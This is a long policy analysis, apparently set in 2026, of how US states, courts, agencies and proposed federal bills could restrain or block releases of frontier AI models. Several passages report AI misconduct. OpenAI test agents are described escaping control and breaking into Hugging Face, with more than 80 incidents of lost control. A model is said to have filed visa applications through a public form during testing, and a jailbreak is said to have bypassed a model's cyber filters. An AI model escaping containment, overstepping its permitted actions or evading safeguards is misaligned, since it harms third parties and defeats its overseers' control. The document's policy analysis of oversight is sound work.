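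California argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, after removing the safeguards it puts on its public products. It also accuses the company of missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The state bases its deception claim on OpenAI's assurances that it strictly controlled such tests. OpenAI's spokesperson said the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

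The fines would probably matter least. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted each incident as one violation by each entity, the fines for 80 incidents would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if it counted violations differently, such as by the number of customers misled. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the practices.

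A court order could do much more. If California wins, a judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly, monitor its agents and describe its safety measures accurately. A judge might even forbid some kinds of training or testing until the company met those conditions. Such an order would impose mandatory restraint on the company's internal work, where the EU's authority is in doubt. But it would bind only OpenAI, could take years, and would depend on a court accepting that unsafe AI testing is a public nuisance. The case is mainly about how OpenAI develops models, so it offers little guidance on when a company must withhold a finished one from customers.

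### Restraint through disclosure

Supporters of the state laws can argue that requiring disclosure changes developers' behaviour without a ban, particularly when the law punishes dishonesty. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects employees who report serious dangers. If a developer publishes a promise to withhold certain models, breaking it may now be illegal, whereas before it would only have brought bad publicity.

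California's suit gives this argument some support. The state could accuse OpenAI of deception partly because the company had made public claims about its testing, and the state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. But the obvious way for a developer to avoid such a claim is to promise less.

Singer and colleagues make a more modest case for SB 53. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. In their view, the law helps by making companies disclose how they manage risk and giving public bodies the means to check. That information can support better rules. Several of the report's contributors have been close to the policy. Singer helped write the earlier California report, and another contributor now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives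 incident reports under SB 53. Singer and colleagues still call the law a "critical first step" and do not present it as a substitute for stronger rules.

The record of 2026 does not show that disclosure laws have made a developer withhold anything. Anthropic announced its restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview three months after SB 53 took effect, but said that even its own policy had not required them. The law is more likely to have influenced OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in August, because the company was applying its published framework and Californian law required large developers to follow theirs. But OpenAI says the framework includes practices beyond what the law demands, and the company had strong reasons of its own to be careful after the Hugging Face break-in, so it is unclear how much the law contributed, if at all.

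The laws have not produced all the information they were meant to, either. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents and answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. SB 53 does not require companies to publish every incident, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. But the attorney general needed subpoenas to learn even the number of incidents. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to build up the outside evaluation that SB 53 left optional.

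## How has the US government restrained models without a new statute?

Congress has passed no law on the release of frontier models, but in June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two such models offline for nearly three weeks. President Trump's administration otherwise relied on voluntary reviews, a signed accord and public warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What the government did | Could a developer lawfully refuse? |
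|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release | Yes |
| 2 June | Ordered agencies to set up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber skills | Yes |
| 12 June | Required a licence for any foreign national to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (withdrawn 30 June) | No |
| 29 September | Signed a safety accord with six companies | Yes |
| 9 October | Told AI companies to report and fix incidents | Unclear: officials called it an obligation but named no penalty |
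| 3 December | Agreed dates for carrying out the accord | Yes |

### A voluntary review

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was already testing some models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to this first, and *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

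Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The most important decision, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", belongs to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. The threshold covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

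Under the framework that the order called for, a developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Anthropic similarly gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April, but under the framework the government helps choose who gets it.

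The order counts the 30 days back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports often described them as a review before public release. Officials could therefore see a model well over a month before the public does, but the order does not specify how long the partners should have it before then.

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. That draft, which Politico published the next day, would have given the government 90 days, according to PPC Land. That is longer than Anthropic waited between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5. Trump postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary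 Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Trump worried that the draft would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, but much of it survived.

The signed order says its section on frontier models does not "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But another clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such an authority ten days later.

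According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problem. Federal systems holding sensitive details about unreleased models could also attract spies and criminals. The order provided no new money, so it was unclear how agencies would pay for the clearinghouse.

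Lawyers doubted that the scheme would stay entirely voluntary. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it voluntary "in form" but thought the classified tests and the review period were significant new procedures. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggested that taking part might become an industry norm. A developer that wants federal contracts or wants to avoid a dispute with the NSA has good reason to cooperate.

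Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) reports that officials went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The public had still not seen it by 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with filters on cybersecurity requests, and Mythos 5, the same model without those filters, to vetted users. On 12 June it received a Commerce Department letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to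 Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown cites public reports that another American company had taken the problem to senior officials after researchers found it.

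Accounts differ on how serious the weakness was. According to reports that Mayer Brown cites, it gave users the model's unrestricted cyber skills, including finding zero-days and writing exploits. If so, the filters that separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5 had failed. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any trick. It described the method as narrow, not a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the weakness down, but the government could have tested its claim about other public models.

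Anthropic also said that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the order came three days after the model's release. Early testing is useful, but an order can still surprise a company if nobody has to reach a decision when the testing ends.

The letter restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everybody the same day because, it said, it could not block foreign users alone at such short notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* shows why blocking only foreign users would have been difficult. Many people use a model through another company's software, or through automated programs that send it requests, so Anthropic and its business customers would have had to work out every end user's nationality. By Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people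 lost access to a commercial product.

Export law was a poor fit because it restricts access by nationality, while the danger came from what any user might do with the model. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality in time, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 with the weakness still in it, while a foreign security team lost access. The order protected Americans from domestic misuse only because Anthropic couldn't comply with it as written.

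The restriction did cover use inside the company, though, which European law may not be able to do. Anthropic needed a licence to let some of its own staff use the model, possibly including people who would have worked on the repair. Security researchers had feared that the 2015 proposal on hacking tools would have a similar effect.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, in which it tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Exporters usually consult published rules to find out whether a product needs a licence, but the department can send one of these letters without first writing a rule for everybody. Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the US used export controls against a specific frontier model.

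Mayer Brown sets out the two powers the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considers both uses novel and raises substantial objections. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, but the letter did not identify any such item for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered a model's weights. If the letter controlled the models themselves, it was the first export control to do so.

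The department also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the department's website. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department the power to control remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it did not already have that power.

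The letter's worldwide scope is even harder to justify under the second power, because the regulation concerns specific countries and the letter covered every foreign person, whatever their country or intended use of the model. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which was probably the quickest way to get its product back. As a result, the company with the most at stake did not put these questions to a judge. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, which made a ruling less likely.

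### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Restoring Mythos 5 first was reasonable because its users were known and had defensive work to do. But they had gone two weeks without its hacking skills because of an order meant to keep those skills from adversaries.

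Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the department's evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented. DW reports, citing a letter that Reuters saw, that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for security risks, address them, and cooperate with the government. Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

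Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* notes that Anthropic had also added safeguards. RANE (2026) adds that when Fable 5 came back on 1 July, it passed some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore left programmers with a weaker model for some of their work.

The order led Anthropic to change the model within 18 days, but it is less clear whether the change was worth making. Anthropic may have closed a real gap, or it may have accepted broader filters than it thought necessary because it was losing customers every day the model was offline. The department had not published a standard for how safe Fable 5 had to be, so outsiders had nothing to compare the result with.

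On 26 June another company announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown quotes the company calling this a "short-term step" before wider release in the coming weeks, while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". As far as the announcement shows, the request had no legal force. But few executives would have ignored it, because it came two weeks after the government had got a rival's main product taken offline.

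### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September the administration had returned to voluntary methods. On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump now wants federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".) The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, who signed for a company that Mascellino calls xAI and the White House calls SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, was not among the six companies.

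The accord sets out four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes what they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
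4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

These arrangements are sensible and address a real weakness, since most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had scored zero for internal audit. But none of the four layers includes a rule for when to withhold a model. A board committee could read an alarming audit, order some repairs and allow the release without breaking the company's commitments.

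The accord also creates no legal requirements. Mascellino reports that the signatories thought turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and that Trump called the accord morally binding. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

Trump soon created a body to carry out the accord, CBS News reported in early October in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, says Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. That organisation would resemble the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but no licensing regulator would back it.

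The Force's first action sounded much tougher than the accord. Anthropic had told the State Department that, during testing, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. Officials processed none of them. On 9 October the Force announced that companies must report and fix such incidents, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The Force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays Axios' report that the announcement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

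It is unclear how binding a duty is when no statute or penalty backs it. A company might well report an incident because it remembers what happened to Fable 5. But if it didn't, the government would have to find an existing law that the company had broken by staying silent.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting 120 days of work that should end in mid-February 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The 120 days are not long for questions that Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, calls "extremely thorny".

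On 3 December the Force and the six companies set deadlines for the accord. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

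The dates make it easier to notice when a company does nothing. They are less helpful for judging whether it does the work well, because the standards are internal and the companies hire the auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, release a new model in January and receive the audit in the summer.

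### Does this amount to approval before release?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think the US may already have something close to licensing. They remark in passing that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, would be "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach".

This is partly true. A developer that has seen the government restrict one model three days after launch has good reason to ask officials before launching its own. The company that limited its release on 26 June acted much like a licence applicant. It showed officials the models, accepted their conditions and waited. The executive order offers developers a regular way to do this and gives officials a part in choosing the first users.

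However, the remark overstates what the law requires. A developer can still release a model without asking for permission, and the model stays available unless officials act. Fable 5 went on sale this way. Anthropic was the only developer that needed a licence to serve foreigners during those 18 days in June, and it needed one only because the department had named its two models in a letter.

Current practice is closer to a release veto, but nobody has published the grounds for using it, and its legal basis is open to serious challenge. It also depends on there being foreign users to keep the model from, so a developer that could prove all its users were American might escape an order like the one in June. The review under the executive order covers only hacking skills. The approval that Hashim and colleagues describe therefore depends mostly on companies' fear of what the government might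 do, and that fear could fade if a court ruled against the department or a new president lost interest.

Hashim had made a related point in October about a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), he wrote that the bill arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. This is a useful warning for supporters of legislation, because a statute that defines when the government may block a model also limits its power to do so in other cases, and a weak one could leave officials with less power than they used in June.

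### Speed, and what it costs

The case for emergency powers is their speed. The Commerce Department acted within three days of Fable 5's release, and Anthropic had begun removing access by that night. The European Commission, by contrast, was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about the summer's break-ins in early December. If a model is helping attackers find unknown flaws in hospital software, a few months of correspondence would be too slow.

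Officials could also reverse the decision quickly, and they lifted the order in under three weeks, once the company had made changes. For a hosted model, a mistaken order of that length does limited damage, while mistakenly delaying an order might do much more. This is a fair argument for letting somebody act before explaining why, as long as they explain afterward.

The developers had no published criteria to go by. Keeping the NSA's tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass a known test, and attackers could learn which skills worry the government most. But officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish who decides, how long they have, what they must tell the developer and how the developer can object. Mayer Brown suggests that once the department has identified the technical features that concern it, it could also publish a control in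 a temporary category of the export list, so that every developer would know what level of capability requires a licence.

A published threshold would also make it easier to treat companies alike. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do everything the demonstration had shown, yet the June letter applied only to Anthropic. If Anthropic was right, the order removed one source of a skill that was still available from OpenAI. Comparing the two models would have exposed the claim if it was wrong, and would have answered Anthropic's complaint that a narrow jailbreak doesn't justify recalling a model because every model has them.

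The lack of criteria also makes it hard to tell whether the government is responding to evidence or to influence. The May draft of the executive order reportedly changed after technology leaders called the president. The June letter reportedly came after another company approached senior officials. Both interventions may have been well founded, but nobody outside the government could check whether they were.

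Anthropic got even less notice. The letter included no specific reasons that the company could answer, and Anthropic says the government gave only verbal evidence for its concern. A day's detailed warning might have let the company fix the weakness, or at least separate its users, without cutting everyone off.

There was also no ready way to appeal. The executive order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer cannot use it to challenge an NSA decision, nor can a hospital left off the list of trusted partners use it to seek a place. A company that receives an export letter can sue, but its product would stay offline during the suit, and it would be suing the department whose permission it needs.

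A president can also drop these arrangements easily. Trump revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety on the day he took office in January 2025, and he or a successor could revoke this one just as quickly. Anthropic complied with the June letter but called for a more durable arrangement. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

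## What would a law with the power to block a release look like?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would let the federal government stop the release of a frontier model. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models. None is law. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered designs of their own, and an older Senate bill would put the Department of Energy in charge. The designs differ in who tests a model, who may block it, and what happens if nobody has decided by the planned release date. Some delay the release until there is a decision, and others let the company go ahead.

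### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system for advanced models. Independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would examine the models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, and wanted a law to require them at every company.

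Licensing suits hacking skills fairly well, because harm may start within days of a release. Its main weakness is that it would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones and make defenders wait too. A law could shorten the wait for defenders by letting approved security teams use a model while the regulator considers wider release, much as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework under which an independent body would license AI companies only if they managed risks, tested models before deployment, governed their data and reported incidents. The framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a model sophisticated enough to need a licence. Many ordinary models now surpass GPT-4, so a rule fixed at that level would cover far more of the industry than the senators intended.

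The same two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill would keep an advanced system out of interstate and foreign commerce until it met the bill's safety criteria. The Department of Energy would run the tests, which would include deliberate attacks on the model and evaluations by third parties. The bill is partly a research programme, because one purpose stated in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is to give Congress the data it needs for federal oversight.

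The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and a company that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025). A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than 2 percent of that. To make such a company wait, the department would have to impose a much larger fine or get a court order.

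The Senate sent this bill to its Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and LegisLetter listed no further action by June 2026. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* contrasts the bill with the aims of Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, who wanted federal rules mainly to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Cruz has since been negotiating a different bill.

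### Government evaluators inside the company

Hashim and colleagues consider the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act the strongest of the three current proposals. Its sponsors are Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They released an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later, but had not formally introduced a bill by 4 December.

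Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would know in advance what the standards required, and the Secretary could use the veto to address dangers the standards had missed. A company could meet every published standard and still have its model blocked, so it would need a way to contest the decision. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, promises "due process" without giving details.

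Testing a model before its developer uses it internally would address dangers that arise before release, which a release veto cannot do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased and were taking a test at the time. Evaluators placed in a company by law also depend on it less than the invited monitors Karpf criticised, though working beside its staff every day may lead them to share the staff's outlook.

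The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, limit what the company puts into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft could prevent a dangerous capability from being developed, which none of the other bills attempts so directly.

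Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest problem, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. That wait is more than eight times the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. The government needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but CAISI already tests models under voluntary agreements, and Congress could make those tests compulsory immediately.

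The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders. Jacobs describes it as a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Until evaluators arrived, it would help only if officials knew about the danger, and they would mostly have to learn of it from the developer, voluntary tests or an attack.

### Private verifiers with a government licence

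Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally backed the new version, though she says they are still talking.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three levels of duty:

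- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year.
- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire an independent verification organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed.

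The auditor checks whether a company has followed its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. No American state law requires anyone to make that second judgment. Both levels of extra duty depend on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale would be exempt from them, no matter how capable its internal model was.

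A verifier would have to report to the company and the regulator at least every six months, naming any serious weakness and recommending corrections. The reports would also cover the company's internal use of its models. The regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing, and a company would find it hard to ignore a correction that the regulator had also seen.

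Verifiers would apply a weaker test. Precautions count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model passes easily. Many people would refuse that gamble, particularly if the benefits went to the company's customers and the damage fell on others.

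The definition of a catastrophe could also exclude a lot of cybercrime. A catastrophe must cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, in "a single incident". If a model helped criminals carry out 500 attacks costing $5 million each, the damage would total $2.5 billion, but a court might treat each attack as a separate incident, too small to qualify.

An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, defends private verifiers, arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet. Several verifiers trying different methods might well develop good tests sooner than one agency. But they would depend on AI companies for their fees. The July bill addresses this by requiring verifiers to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a close reading of the bill,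 adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent.

The same analysis found that the July bill would give the government a lot of information but let it act only on large events. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Trahan's office, lists a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting rules. The US attorney general and state attorneys general who had opted in could seek it. A June draft of the bill would have let an attorney general ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner article.

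Trahan's revised bill would give the government power to block dangerous models. But it still sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials could not justify blocking a model by showing that it had failed a published standard. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that the government must set enforceable standards itself, and called this the minimum they expect of any federal law.

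Verification under the July text might not start much sooner than the SAFE draft's main measures. The regulator would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and once it licensed the first one, the largest developers could take another year to hire a verifier. These periods add up to about 18 months, even if the regulator issued the first licence on the day the rules were due.

### A judge's order

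Anthropic's plan would let a court decide whether to block a release. Politico published a leaked discussion draft of the company's bill on 16 October, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) relays Politico's account of it. Outside evaluators would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal court to block the model's release or use.

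The draft sets a high bar for blocking a release. There must be a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that the model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a biological weapon, a model escaping its developer's control, or a model conducting a cyberattack. If a criminal asks a model for an exploit and then launches the attack, a defence lawyer could argue that the criminal conducted it, not the model.

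There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. Unlike the June letter that took Anthropic's models offline, a court hearing would make the government produce evidence and let the company answer it. Federal judges can also act quickly, sometimes issuing temporary orders within hours.

But the draft makes the government's task harder. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the judge need not consider the harm of leaving the model available. That objection is a little overstated, because the judge would already have found an imminent risk of catastrophe. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem, because a model might be very likely to enable a disaster within a year even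 if no one could show that one was about to happen.

Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act's licences directly address this problem. Hashim does prefer Anthropic's draft to the July FRONTIER bill on company security, failures to contain a model and the risks of automated AI research.

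Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October that Anthropic would revise its leaked AI safety bill after a backlash over safety. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

Amodei asked for stronger measures a month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted to make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. His proposals are closer to the SAFE draft than to his company's October bill.

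### A compulsory test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI's legislative blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate a frontier model before release but would not let it block the release. The developer would make that decision, and could release the model even if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which published an annotated copy of the blueprint, concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

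Without a deadline, an agency could block a model by never finishing its review. But if the model can be released when the agency misses the deadline, a developer gains by handing over materials late. Congress could pause the deadline while the developer owes the agency information, and could allow one extension.

A test without a veto would still do some good. The developer would learn about weaknesses it had missed and would find it harder to plead ignorance if victims later sued. But the test would work best on companies that already wanted to be careful. A company under pressure from a rival could release the model the day after reading an alarming report.

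### The designs side by side

The table compares the five designs that would let somebody block a model's release. A dash means the accounts of that design give no detail on that point.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act (July text unless stated) | Anthropic's October draft | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Advanced models | Frontier models | More than 10^26 training operations; company size for the strictest duties | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Advanced systems, defined by how much computing their training took |
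| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators | Verifiers with a government licence | Evaluators who certify themselves | Department of Energy, with third parties |
| Who decides | The government must approve | The Commerce Secretary can block | The developer, but the government can block under the revised bill | A federal judge | The government, under set safety criteria |
| If testing runs late | The model waits | The model probably waits | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | The model waits |
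| Internal use | — | Tests come first | Verifiers assess it; companies report on it every three months | A judge can suspend use as well as release | — |
| Penalty | — | Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | — | At least $1 million per day |
| Liability | — | For models' unintended actions against third parties | — | — | — |
| State law | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | July: overrides state frontier laws; revised: stronger laws survive | Overrides state frontier laws | — |
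| Start | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months | Company duties after one year; verification later | — | Testing programme within 90 days |

### One model under each design

Suppose a large company finishes training a model on day 1. By day 10, its own tests show that the model can build working attacks on software used by hospitals and banks. The company adds filters that it believes are good enough and plans a public release on day 30, but the filters have a gap. Outside testers start work on day 10 and need 40 days to find it. Criminals would find it after 20 days of public access and launch serious attacks 10 days later, on day 60. Assume that each law is already fully in force.

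Under the MONITOR Act, the verifier is still testing on day 30, so the company has no approval and cannot release the model. The verifier finds the gap on day 50, and the company repairs it before any criminal has used the model. The regulator can then approve the model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would produce much the same result, with the Department of Energy doing the testing.

The SAFE evaluators already work inside the company and can start on day 1. They find the gap on day 41, and the company's staff cannot use the model until the evaluators have tested it for internal use. Release on day 30 would probably be unlawful, because the law requires testing before deployment. If Congress had passed the law only recently, the evaluators would not be inside the company yet. The Secretary could issue an emergency order, but might not know that one was needed until attacks began on day 60.

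Under the July FRONTIER text, the company publishes its report and releases the model on day 30. The verifier finds the gap on day 50 and can send a supplemental report without waiting for the next regular one. A sensible company would repair its filters that day, ten days before the attacks, although some criminals might already have working exploits. If the company refused, the government would have to intervene, and Trahan's revised bill would give it clearer power to do so.

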